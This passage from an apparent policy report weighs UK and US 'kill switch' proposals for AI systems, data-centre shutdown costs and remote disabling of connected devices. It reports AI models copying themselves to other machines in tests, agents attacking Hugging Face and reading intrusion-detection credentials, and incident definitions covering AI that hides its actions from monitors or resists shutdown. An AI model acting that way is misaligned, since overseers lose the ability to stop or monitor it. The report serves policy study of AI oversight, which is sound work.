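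A backup of a model does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips. If a model is running only in Britain, shutting it down stops it, and it stays stopped unless someone with a copy restarts it. The exception is a model that has already copied itself to another machine and started running there. Some models did this in AISI's tests, although copying a file in a test is easier than finding and paying for the chips to run it unnoticed.

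Closing a data centre is a poor way to stop a popular commercial AI service, because engineers design such services to survive the loss of a building. The provider runs copies of the model in several data centres, and its software sends each request to one that is working. If the London site loses power, the software may automatically send British customers' requests to Dublin or Frankfurt within a minute or two. The provider can withdraw the model everywhere with the tools it uses to release updates, so an order to the provider could work where an order to close the building would fail. New clause 12 did not specify who would receive an order to shut down an AI system, or whether the order would cover copies of the system abroad.

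Nobody can withdraw a freely downloadable model, but each running copy needs a computer. If attackers are running a copy on a British server, shutting down the server stops that copy. The attackers then have to rent another server, download the model again and set up their agents, which might take a few hours.

### An attack on hospitals, hour by hour

Suppose criminals rent a server with eight AI chips in a London data centre and load a 500-gigabyte downloadable model. They set agents to break into NHS trusts, the organisations that run English hospitals. The agents get into the first trust at 01:00 on a Tuesday and into another every two hours. The times in the table are invented.

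| Time | What happens | Length of the step | Trusts broken into so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | The attack begins | – | 1 |
| 09:00 | Hospital staff notice that something is wrong | 8 hours | 5 |
| 13:00 | The National Cyber Security Centre traces the attack to the London building | 4 hours | 7 |
| 15:00 | The minister reads the advice and signs an order | 2 hours | 8 |
| 15:30 | The operator cuts power to the server | 30 minutes | 8 |

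The minister and the operator account for two and a half of the attack's fourteen and a half hours. If they had taken only half an hour in total, the agents would have broken into seven trusts instead of eight. If hospital staff had noticed the attack after one hour instead of eight, the agents would have broken into four. The delay in noticing matters most here, and a shutdown power does not shorten it.

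Eight hours is probably optimistic. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Critics of the kill switch point out that people took months to discover some attacks by AI agents, and the break-ins were largely over by then, according to Arab48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026, in Arabic). Automatic monitoring by developers helps only partly. In one Anthropic test, it reliably caught 8 of 40 simulated attacks, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

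The result changes if the operator refuses to act and the minister has no clear power to order it to. Officials might then spend the night preparing emergency regulations. If the power went off at 08:30 on Wednesday, the agents would have broken into sixteen trusts, twice as many as in the previous scenario, and the missing legal power would have caused the most damaging delay. This scenario supports new clause 12, but its weak point is the refusal, because an operator has little reason to protect a criminal customer who has broken the contract. If the Bill becomes law, the minister could also try a Part 4 direction first.

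The length of the delay also depends on what the attackers have prepared. If they had a second server abroad with the model already loaded, their agents could resume at about 15:45, and the shutdown would have delayed them by a quarter of an hour. Without a spare, they would have to rent a server, spend more than an hour downloading the weights over a 1-gigabit connection and restore their records, which would take perhaps three hours in total.

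Three hours could be enough to end the attack if the defenders use them well. By 15:30 the National Cyber Security Centre may know which flaw the agents are exploiting, and other trusts could fix it or disconnect the vulnerable system before the agents return. If they don't, the agents will attack the same hospitals later that evening. The centre could send out much of its advice on fixing or disconnecting the system at 13:00, without waiting for a shutdown. The shutdown would not repair the eight trusts already affected, where any file-scrambling program the agents left behind could keep running without them.

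A shutdown would prevent even less damage in a faster attack. If the agents broke into a trust every ten minutes, they would be inside 49 by the time anybody noticed at 09:00. So a shutdown helps most when an attack takes days, or when the first sign of trouble comes before most of the damage.

### Why a limited switch might still be worth having

Supporters can accept all this and still argue that a machine in London is Britain's responsibility. American police cannot lawfully turn off a server in Slough, so if British ministers have no effective way to do it, the decision rests with the building's operator and its customer. The Government's reasoning also works badly as a general rule, because every country could say that blocking a model at home would not prevent its misuse elsewhere. If they all refused to act for that reason, no country would have a shutdown power.

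New clause 12 does not fully fit this reply, because its test covered only systems that the Bill protects. If agents in a London data centre were attacking French hospitals, British ministers could not have used the clause to stop them, even though nobody would be better placed to do so.

The need to prepare early is a better argument, and it grows stronger as ministers encourage companies to build AI data centres. Arguing for a similar American law, Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, writes that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". If Britain waits, it may have the computing capacity before it has worked out how to shut it down. Acting now carries a smaller risk, because operators might spend money preparing for a kind of emergency that never happens here.

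In November 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published an analysis of what governments could do about a rogue AI already running on computers around the world. RAND considered exploding a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue one. It found that none of these was a reliable remedy and that all could do great harm. A British shutdown order would be no use in that situation either. It could help earlier, when a few hours matter most, if the system had started in Britain and had not yet spread abroad.

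### The American AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would cover the largest AI companies wherever their models run, whereas the British proposal, new clause 12, focused on data centres.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the company offering it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could change these definitions by rule, but as written, they would cover only a few companies.

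Those companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the model down completely. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring a series of milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. New clause 12 had no comparable steps. For a hospital that relies on a model, going back to last year's version could be much better than having no model.

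The Secretary could order any of these actions, in proportion to the danger, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence first. Any of these would count as an incident:

- somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage
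- a system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only one of these items requires any damage, so an American official could act on a warning sign that would not have met the test in new clause 12. Read literally, the last item is broad enough to cover an AI office assistant that deletes the wrong emails while pursuing a goal nobody gave it, so the proportionality requirement would have to prevent absurd orders.

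The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could appeal, but the order would stay in force while officials considered the appeal. A company that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

The bill has gaps that resemble the British ones. It excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that its sponsors cite as the reason for it. Lieu also accepts that the bill doesn't reach downloadable models. In an August interview republished by his office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he called them "a difficult problem" because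 people can change them however they like once they are released. The American bill would not cover the criminals in the hospital example, whereas a British power over data centres could at least reach their server.

On 26 November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members take office on 3 January. Otherwise it lapses and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They have some reason for optimism about the House, where Democrats will have a majority and Lieu will be the party's fourth-ranking member. There is also Republican support beyond Moran. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who opposes a pause in AI development, said in October that companies should have a way to stop a system that "goes rogue", according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. A bill would still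 need the support of the Senate and the President, and Donald Trump has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity.

This American bill could matter more for Britain than any British one. If the Secretary ordered an American company to shut a model down completely, it would stop working in Britain as well as in the United States. That would help if the model were dangerous, but British hospitals and banks that use it would also lose access, through the decision of a government British voters did not elect. British ministers would have no formal part in that decision, since the bill gives foreign governments no right to request an order or be notified of one.

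### Several switches at once

If the American bill passed and Britain adopted something like new clause 12, each power could cover some cases the other misses. The American government could order a large developer to withdraw its model, and the British government could order a data centre to disconnect a criminal's server. ControlAI supports both proposals.

Shutdowns would not work well if governments ordered them one after another. In the hospital example, the minister and the operator needed two and a half hours to act, while prepared attackers needed fifteen minutes to move. A government that started its own procedure only when the agents arrived on its territory would always be too late. Governments would have to agree in advance on what counted as an emergency, know where the attackers' other servers were and give their orders at the same time.

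The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty to which both Britain and the United States belong, offers a modest precedent. Each member country must run a contact point that answers at any hour, mainly to help investigators preserve evidence and trace suspects. Governments could extend this arrangement to urgent shutdown requests, with each acting only against machines on its own territory. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would be one place to negotiate this, though he has not said that it will include shutdown orders.

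Controlling very large models would require fewer countries to take part, because such models need so many chips. Epoch AI found that the United States and China together had about 90 per cent of the supercomputing power it could identify. An agreement between the two would cover most of the places where anybody could train a superintelligent system, but it would be extremely hard to reach. Guthrie argued in October that "China's not going to stop" developing AI. Switching off one dangerous system is a smaller request than a general pause, but the same distrust would get in the way.

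Criminals who attack with smaller models can rent a suitable server in dozens of countries. Each additional country with a working switch makes it a little harder for them to find somewhere to run an attack, and Britain is one of the more useful countries to include because it has a large data centre market.

### Reactions to the refusal

Arab48 reports that, despite his criticism, the former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo thought having switches was better than not having them, but wanted British politicians to concentrate on persuading the United States to adopt rules that would meaningfully slow AI development. A minister could agree with those priorities and still support new clause 12, which would have taken little diplomatic effort.

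Other critics say that a switch would work only if the big technology companies adopted it widely, especially in the United States. They are right about the most advanced models. Their objection also supports the American bill more than it weakens the case for a British one.

Before the refusal, ITPro quoted Simon Edwards, chief executive of the security testing company SE Labs, as saying that autonomous AI was already "a huge threat" to businesses and infrastructure. He wanted lawmakers to prioritise a national cyber strategy that took AI into account, which is closer to the Government's preference for general security than to Sobel's clause.

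The second part of the spokesperson's statement, which attracted less attention, said that companies have "a clear responsibility" to make their products safe and to invest in security. If developers reliably stopped their own dangerous systems, ministers would have much less need of a switch. Four days later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that lawmakers might need to make kill switches at AI companies compulsory and open to outside checks (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Jack Clark*). In June he had complained that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal" (*Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026, a BBC report on the website of Lieu's office). Anthropic would benefit from a rule that also bound its competitors, but its doubt that responsibility without compulsion is enough is still awkward for the Government.

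### Which threats the Government's argument covers

The Government's premises are true of some threats and beside the point for others.

| Threat | Do the premises hold? | What a British shutdown could do |
|---|---|---|
| An American company builds a superintelligent system in the United States | Yes, both | Almost nothing |
| Criminals misuse a foreign company's model that also runs in British data centres | Yes, but the company can close their account anywhere | Little, if the order closes a building; more, if it reaches the company |
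| Criminals run a downloadable model on British servers | The model may come from abroad, but the attack does not | Stop that server, and delay attackers who have no spare |
| A developer in Britain loses control of a system it is testing | No | Stop the system completely, if no copy is running elsewhere |

Of these cases, criminals using British servers are the most likely to give a minister a reason to use the power soon. A dangerous system being trained or tested in Britain is probably the rarest case today, because companies do so little of the most advanced development there. A shutdown would achieve most in that case, which will become more likely if the data centres that ministers are trying to attract are built and developers start to train and test their strongest models in them.

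## What harm a shutdown power could do

A shutdown order can do harm even when it works as intended. Sobel reminded MPs on 2 June that data centres are now part of Britain's "critical national infrastructure" (Parallel Parliament). That is a reason to want a way to stop an AI system that is attacking from inside a data centre, but also a reason to be slow to turn the centre off, because other servers there may belong to a hospital or a bank.

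### Everyone else in the building

No government is known to have closed a data centre to stop an AI system, so the best evidence of how a closure would affect other customers comes from accidents. In July 2022 a heatwave overwhelmed the cooling in both data centres of Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, and 371 of its IT systems stopped working. Staff went back to paper, and the trust took until September to restore the last systems.

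The South Korean government had a worse failure on 26 September 2025, when a battery caught fire in its data centre in Daejeon. The fire damaged 96 systems, and officials turned off another 551 as a precaution, which makes this the closest example to a shutdown order. Two weeks later, fewer than half of the affected public services were working again. An undamaged data centre should recover much faster, because the fire also damaged the building's power and cooling.

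A better-known and much larger failure came on 20 October 2025, when a software fault at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, disrupted its data centres in northern Virginia for about 15 hours. It affected around 140 of Amazon's own services, and people reported problems with more than 3,500 companies to the monitoring site Downdetector. In Britain, some Lloyds and Halifax customers could not reach their accounts, and the tax authority's website also had problems. Parametrix, which insures against cloud failures, estimated the direct cost to American companies at $500 million to $650 million.

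On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and many English GP practices lost access to patients' records. Parametrix estimated that the fault cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand, which took days.

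These two figures are best read as upper limits. Amazon's Virginia region consists of many buildings, and CrowdStrike's fault hit computers worldwide, so closing one building in Slough would cost far less. Large companies also spread their services over several buildings, so a closure would most hurt customers who keep everything in one place, such as a hospital trust with a few rented racks. A popular AI service can move to another site within minutes, so a badly chosen shutdown order could do more damage to the hospital than to its target.

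*Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an A-Team Insight article for financial technology professionals about new clause 12, adds that trading systems, settlement (the exchange of money and shares after a trade) and compliance records may all depend on the same building. Interrupting them could create new market risks while officials were dealing with the original emergency.

Security teams may also be using the system that the minister wants to stop. Smith points out that AI has become essential for fixing security flaws as fast as attackers look for them, and gives the example of researchers who used OpenAI's tools in October to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites. If criminals were misusing the same model, shutting it down would also take it away from the defenders, while closing the criminals' account would not.

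Supporters reply that the minister can order the shutdown of one AI system and leave the rest of the building alone. This is a good answer where a cloud company runs the machines. A-Team Insight agrees that this is more proportionate, but warns that without a record of which programs, accounts and databases belong to the system, officials may have to either leave it running or cut off people who have nothing to do with it. New clause 12 did not list keeping such a record as a duty, although ministers could have added it in regulations.

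Stopping the model may not be enough. An agent may already have started jobs on other machines, and those jobs will carry on without it. A well-drafted order would therefore also require the operator to cancel the agent's passwords and clear its queue of tasks.

### Attacks on the switch

Equipment that can shut down a data centre would be a target for anyone who wants to stop one. In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and used the companies' own remote controls to disconnect about 30 substations. Around 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. The equipment worked as designed, so the hackers did not have to defeat it. Staff restored power by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand.

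In 2017 attackers broke into the controllers that were meant to bring a Saudi petrochemical plant to a safe stop in an emergency. The plant shut down, apparently because the attackers had made a mistake. Investigators feared that they had wanted to disable the protection so that it would not stop a later accident. An attacker might likewise use a data centre's kill switch to cut off hospitals whose systems run there, or disable the switch so that the minister's order had no effect. An AI agent that had escaped its developer's control might also disable the switch, and the agents in the July incident did read stored credentials for OpenAI's intrusion detection tool.

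Faking a shutdown order may be easier than attacking the equipment. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' details to hackers who posed as police officers with urgent requests. Both companies have large legal departments, while the night manager of a data centre would have less help checking whether an order was real.

New clause 12 handled the delivery of shutdown orders better than the Government's Bill, because it would have required a secure line for them. Narayan told MPs in February that a minister could have a Part 4 direction delivered by hand, by post or by email, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53* (2026). Those methods are sensible for an instruction to replace a supplier over six months. But email is easy to imitate, and an operator should hesitate before acting on an emailed order to cut the power.

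A secure line can confirm who is giving a shutdown order, but not whether they should be giving it. On 7 July 2005, after the London bombings, the City of London Police asked the mobile company O2 to reserve its network around Aldgate for emergency workers. The group in charge of the response had already decided against doing so anywhere. O2 checked that the request came from the police and restricted the network for nearly five hours. The London Assembly's inquiry found that hundreds of thousands of calls, and possibly more than a million, had failed to connect.

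Much of the danger depends on the design of the switch. New clause 12 did not require a button in Whitehall. A telephone line to the operator and an engineer who walks to the right rack could have been enough. Attackers could not trigger that kind of shutdown over the internet, as they might with the remote off switch in a smart meter. A manual shutdown would take perhaps half an hour longer, or more at a site with no staff overnight. In most attacks that delay would matter much less than the hours or days before anyone noticed the problem, so manual switches seem preferable.

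The operator could also ring back on a number it already held and require two named officials to agree. CMS's *UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a law firm's advice to electricity companies, recommends legal and board-level checks that ministers are acting within their powers when they give a direction under the Bill, with a quick way to escalate the decision. This would help against a fake, but few boards can meet within half an hour on a Friday night. Exercises are the time to settle who may approve an order, but they need care too. In January 2018 a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the whole state a warning of an incoming missile, which officials took 38 minutes to correct.

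### False alarms and hesitation

On the morning of the CrowdStrike failure, many people assumed that hackers were responsible, and the company's chief executive had to announce that it was not a cyber-attack. A minister who had responded by closing data centres would have caused further serious disruption.

A short calculation gives a rough idea of how sure a minister should be before ordering a shutdown. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real and that the minister has identified the right system, *S* the damage the shutdown would prevent in that case, and *C* the harm it would do to everybody else. The order is worth giving if *p* × *S* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *S*.

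The table assumes that stopping one system costs other people £2 million and that closing a large data centre for a day costs them £200 million, roughly half of Parametrix's estimate for the Amazon failure. It also assumes that a shutdown prevents a quarter of the total damage, because an attack is usually well advanced before anyone notices it. The table includes three real attacks for scale, beginning with the one on Synnovis, and its last row is invented. The attack on Marks & Spencer cost the company about £300 million in profit in 2025, according to Miller. The attack that closed Jaguar Land Rover's factories later that year cost the British economy about £1.9 billion, according to the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a body that grades such incidents.

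| Total damage | Damage a shutdown prevents | Certainty needed to stop one system | Certainty needed to close the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| £32.7 million (Synnovis) | £8 million | 24% | Never worth it |
| £300 million (Marks & Spencer) | £75 million | 3% | Never worth it |
| £1.9 billion (Jaguar Land Rover) | £475 million | 0.4% | 42% |
| £10 billion | £2.5 billion | 0.1% | 8% |

On these assumptions, closing a whole data centre makes sense only if the total damage would exceed £800 million. Even in an emergency on the scale of the Jaguar Land Rover attack, the minister would need to be 42 per cent sure. A minister could have met the legal test in new clause 12 with less certainty, so the clause would have allowed some orders that did more harm than good.

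The very low figures for stopping one system hold if it belongs to a single customer whom few people would miss. But if it is a commercial model that thousands of businesses use, the cost could be closer to that of closing the building. A minister who acted on a 3 per cent chance would also be wrong 97 times in 100, and operators would soon stop treating the orders as urgent.

The calculation includes only financial costs. King's College Hospital found that a delayed blood test during the Synnovis attack had contributed to a patient's death. Including deaths would not necessarily strengthen the case for a shutdown, because closing a building that holds another hospital's records could also kill someone.

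Whether the power is worth having also depends on how often ministers would need it. Suppose that 100 data centres each spend £100,000 a year on equipment, secure lines and exercises, or £10 million in total, and that ministers give one mistaken order every ten years. To pay for itself, the scheme would have to stop an attack on the Jaguar Land Rover scale at least once every 46 years if ministers only ever stop single systems, or once every nine years if they always close whole buildings.

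Only emergencies in which the power changes what happens count in its favour, so the case for it is weaker than it looks. Most operators would turn off a criminal's server when asked, and in some other cases an existing law would be enough. If the power made the difference in only one emergency in ten, an emergency of that size would have to happen roughly every five years to justify it, even with single-system orders. The case therefore depends heavily on how often an operator would refuse or fail to respond, and nobody has good evidence about that. Supporters can fairly add that the exercises would also make voluntary shutdowns quicker, a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone refusing.

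A minister may also wait too long. In the same £1.9 billion attack, if there is an even chance that officials have found the right system, shutting it down at once is worth about £235 million on average. If the minister waits for certainty and a shutdown by then prevents only a tenth of the damage, the average gain falls to £94 million. Closing the whole building at once would still be worth about £37 million on average, but once the minister is certain, it would cost £200 million to prevent £190 million of damage.

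Ministers also have a personal reason to wait. The public will blame a minister who closes a data centre by mistake, but will mostly blame the attackers for damage done during a delay. No statute will remove that temptation, but smaller and more reversible steps can weaken it. Cutting a building's outside connections for an hour is still serious, but the minister can reverse it quickly.

### Political misuse and lost investment

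Ministers might also use the power for purposes that Parliament never intended. Several critics raised this concern about Part 4 of the Bill early in 2026, before new clause 12 existed. Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, accepted that ministers needed the power to give directions but wanted them to use it only "in extremis" and under closer oversight (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2026)). techUK, the technology industry's trade body, described national security as a "largely self-defined term" that governments had often abused, and asked for more objective wording (*Briefing on the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)).

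The civil-liberties groups Liberty and Privacy International sent MPs joint evidence on the Bill in February, and so did Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. Open Rights Group's *Digital Sovereignty Cybersecurity Bill Briefing* (2026), written for the second reading in January, warned that foreign governments could have British services switched off. It did not discuss what British ministers might do with their own powers.

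New clause 12 partly met techUK's complaint, because its test for an emergency listed specific kinds of harm. It also required a report to Parliament within seven days, whereas ministers can withhold a Part 4 direction from Parliament on national security grounds. Narayan told MPs that the national security need for a direction would not by itself justify keeping it secret, and that Parliament should expect to see many directions.

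A determined minister could still try to misuse the clause. Suppose protesters are organising through a messaging service in a London data centre, and an AI agent has recently broken into a railway company's computers from the same building. The minister could cite the railway attack to close the building, which would also silence the protesters. Governments do misuse shutdown powers. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many during protests or wars. In Britain, David Cameron told MPs during the riots of August 2011 that the Government was considering whether to stop suspected rioters from using social media, though it later dropped the idea.

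Closing a data centre would be a poor way to censor a messaging service. The service could move to another building, perhaps abroad, while the minister would have to explain to banks and hospitals why they had lost their systems. Section 132 of the Communications Act already gives ministers a more direct means, so the clause would have added little to the powers of a British government that wanted to censor.

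The fear of losing investment also comes mostly from comments on the Bill. techUK complained that the Bill left too much to later regulations, that the Government had not previously consulted data centres, and that one company might have to answer to up to 14 regulators for the same service. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, Microsoft wanted an exemption for data centres that exist only to run a company's own cloud service, to avoid two sets of duties for the same work. Companies that dislike this uncertainty would probably dislike new clause 12 more, since it left even the time allowed for a shutdown to regulations. But neither Mark Boost of Civo nor A-Team Insight, in commenting on the kill switch itself, predicted that investors would leave.

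Mondaq reports that investors have committed £45 billion to British data centres since July 2024, when the Government announced the Bill. Most of that money probably came before anyone had proposed a kill switch, so it shows only that ordinary cyber-security rules did not deter investors. The chance of an order at any one site would be tiny. If ministers closed one building every ten years and chose among 100, each would close on average once in a thousand years.

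Lenders and large customers may care about who pays for losses from a shutdown. New clause 12, printed in full in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, allowed the High Court to order compensation when officials themselves had closed premises or turned off systems because they suspected an offence. It gave no such right to an operator that obeyed the minister's order at once, or to a hospital whose systems were in the same data centre. An operator that refused and waited for officials might therefore have had a better claim than one that cooperated.

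Parliament could promise compensation to operators that comply and to customers who had no part in the emergency. That would reassure investors, give operators a reason to act quickly, and make the Treasury bear the cost of a mistake. But a minister deciding whether to close a large data centre would know that the public might have to pay £200 million, and could hesitate even longer.

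## Remote off switches in connected devices and foreign services

A hospital can lose a system it relies on without any order from a British minister, because device makers can often change their products' software from abroad and cloud companies can close customers' accounts. Most of the MPs who raised this danger on 16 June talked about a little-known component.

### How a maker could stop a device through its cellular module

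A cellular module is a small circuit board that connects a device to the mobile network. It has a modem, a processor and memory, and uses a SIM. Graeme Downie, a Labour MP, told the Commons that smart meters, traffic lights, medical devices and parts of the energy grid contain modules, according to Hansard.

The module runs its own software, called firmware, and its maker needs a way to fix faults in it. The module contacts the maker's server, either on its own or when prompted by a message, and downloads the new firmware over the mobile network. It then checks the firmware's digital signature, a code that only someone with the maker's secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the module installs the firmware and restarts. This check blocks firmware from strangers, but not from the maker or anyone who can compel the maker or steal the key.

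A malicious maker could send firmware that stopped the module from connecting. A card payment terminal would then be useless, while a traffic light that uses its module only to report faults would keep working. The damage would be worst in devices that take commands through the module, or that run their main program on its processor to save the cost of a second chip. Downie warned that the harmful firmware might stay hidden for weeks or months and that proving who was responsible would be "nigh on impossible".

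A device can also fail without any hostility. Another MP pointed out that if a maker stopped sending updates, known flaws would stay open to criminals. A bankruptcy or a lapsed contract could stop the updates.

Two companies may have remote access to the same device. The module's maker can change the module's firmware, and the device's maker can use the module to reach the device's other computers. If a city replaced the Chinese module in a Chinese bus with a British one, the bus maker could still send updates through the new module.

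Downie said that factories in China make more than 70 per cent of the cellular modules used worldwide. In oral evidence published by UK Parliament, an MP put Chinese firms' share of the world market at 66.8 per cent in 2022. The two figures measure different things, because a European firm may have its modules assembled in China, and neither gives the share in British devices. China is a very large buyer of modules, so the Chinese share elsewhere is probably lower, though still high enough to matter. At the same hearing, Professor Carr agreed that Chinese technology was "pervasive" in Britain but did not want the country to cut itself off from the supplier.

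### Buses in Norway and tractors in Chechnya

Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, has produced the best evidence on what a manufacturer can do remotely. In 2025 its engineers took two electric buses into a mine, where outside signals could not reach them, and examined their electronics. They tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL.

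Yutong could connect to its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM, to update software and diagnose faults. It could also access the system controlling the battery and power supply, so Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. Nobody could drive the bus remotely, and its cameras had no internet connection. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the network. Yutong replied that it obeys the law wherever it operates and uses the data for maintenance.

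MPs gave a more alarming account on 16 June. Downie said that Norway had found "exactly the same kill switch technology" in both buses, which was wrong about the Dutch bus. Matt Western spoke of hundreds of buses in Norway and Denmark that "had kill switches". Ruter had found that one model had an ordinary update channel that could serve as a switch. Movia, which runs buses in Copenhagen, began investigating its own Yutong vehicles after the Norwegian results came out.

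In November 2025 Britain's Department for Transport said it was working with the National Cyber Security Centre to understand the technical basis of the Norwegian and Danish concerns. According to press reports at the time, Britain had about 700 Yutong buses. The department does not appear to have published a technical report like Ruter's, so the public evidence about British buses still comes mostly from a test of one bus near Oslo. An MP said on 16 June that Transport for London had 500 Chinese buses on order or on the streets. Ruter's finding may not apply to them, because manufacturers design their update systems differently.

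Downie's other example was a remote lock used on stolen farm machines. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some ended up about 700 miles away in Chechnya, where the thieves could not start them because they had been locked remotely. Downie credited the American manufacturer with the lock. CNN's account came from a local contact, who also said that the thieves were looking for a way around the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

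The tractor case shows that a remote lock can work across a front line, but the rightful owner wanted the machines locked, so it is not an example of a maker acting against its customer. Commercial disputes offer closer examples. In 2022 several Polish trains would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop brought in Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who reported finding code that locked a train after it had spent time at rival workshops. The manufacturer, Newag, denied putting it there. In November 2024 solar inverters (boxes that convert a panel's output for household use) from the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States during a dispute with a distributor. Deye blamed an automatic check of whether the units were authorised for that market.

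Manufacturers can disable connected devices remotely, and at least one such lock has worked in wartime. There is no public evidence that the Chinese government has ordered a company to disable devices abroad. Downie's argument about intention rests on China's national intelligence law, which requires companies to assist the state's intelligence agencies. The law makes such an order possible, but it is not evidence that anyone plans to give one.

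Sceptics can add that a company that disabled its customers' devices even once would lose its export business. That is a strong deterrent in peacetime, but a weak one in a war over Taiwan, when the exports would probably have stopped anyway. A government saving a switch for a war would also avoid using it beforehand, so the lack of past cases is less reassuring than it seems. But the same reasoning would cast suspicion on every foreign maker, including American ones. A more useful question is how much would stop if a maker did use its access, and how quickly the owner could get the devices working again.

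### The amendments on modules

Downie and Chi Onwurah tabled three proposals for the June debate. Amendment 4 would have made explicit that security regulations under clause 29 could cover risks from "embedded communications components manufactured outside the UK". Amendment 5 would have added such components to the list of things a Part 4 direction can cover. Onwurah's new clause 19 would have required ministers to publish, within six months, a review of the risks from module providers that a foreign state owns or controls.

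The three proposals do not quite fit the worry behind them. "Manufactured outside the UK" covers Swiss modules as well as Chinese ones, and since Britain makes few modules, it would cover nearly all of them. New clause 19 could have been too narrow, because the largest Chinese module makers are not simply state companies, and the Government could have disputed whether Beijing "controls" them. Amendment 5 would have changed little in law, since a direction can already require almost anything. Its main value would have been to show ministers that Parliament expected them to use the power on modules.

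Before the debate, Downie and Onwurah met the minister handling the Bill in the Lords. Downie told MPs that an official at the meeting had suggested there was no need for concern because the threat was "theoretical", and replied that "most threats are theoretical until they are not theoretical". The account is Downie's alone, and Downie has a stake in the argument as parliamentary chair of the Campaign for Secure Technology, which helped prepare the amendments and the speech. "Theoretical" was accurate for the Yutong bus, since Ruter had used the phrase "in theory", but it was a poor reason for doing nothing because Ruter had established that the access existed and had started to restrict it.

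Ministers had been giving cautious answers for some time. In March 2024 Lord Alton, a peer who campaigns on human rights in China, asked about a report by the Coalition on Secure Technology that called for a ban on Chinese-made modules in critical infrastructure. The Government replied that it continued to monitor the threat (Alton 2024). In a written answer in November 2025, Narayan listed four laws that protect critical infrastructure (Parallel Parliament, *National Security*, 2025). One of them, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, bans easily guessed default passwords and requires companies to say how long they will provide security updates. Those rules help against hackers but don't restrict a maker that sends a harmful update signed with its own valid key.

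On 16 June Narayan told MPs that the Bill was "intentionally technology and incident-agnostic", that it concentrated on "structural chokepoints", and that ministers could use other laws on investment, procurement and telecoms. There is a decent case for this approach, because a statute that named cellular modules would be out of date once makers moved the same functions into another chip, and it would not cover the bus maker's access. But someone still has to decide which components matter, and when Downie asked what assessment the Government had made of modules, Narayan promised to answer later.

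Neither MP pressed the proposals to a vote, and Onwurah accepted an assurance that Narayan would work with the science and technology committee on risks from particular technologies. Narayan wrote to MPs on 14 July about the assessment of the threat from modules and the protections in the legislation, according to UK Parliament.

The Government's August amendments went further than that reply. Martin (2026) explains in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that the amendments adapt the powers ministers used to force the Chinese company Huawei out of Britain's 5G networks. They would create a vendor-related direction that is not specific to any technology but would let ministers do nearly everything Downie wanted for modules.

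The power to give orders would be weaker for this purpose because the Government need not name the supplier, although it would have to announce that it had given an order and to whom. If ministers told one bus company to remove a dangerous module, another might keep buying the same module because nobody had warned it.

Onwurah also gave MPs a commercial reason to act. British parliamentarians visiting Washington the previous week had heard that the United States was likely to restrict Chinese modules. British manufacturers that use them could then lose the American market, whatever the British Government decides about the security risk.

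### American cloud companies and the Fable 5 order

A cloud service is easier to switch off than a bus, because the provider owns the machines and only has to close the account. Onwurah, citing the competition regulator, told MPs that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft together have 70 to 80 per cent of Britain's public cloud market. She had asked ministers for seven years how much the Government depended on the two companies and found that nobody tracked this across departments. Crown Hosting, the data centre service set up for the public sector, holds only 4 per cent of the Government's older systems.

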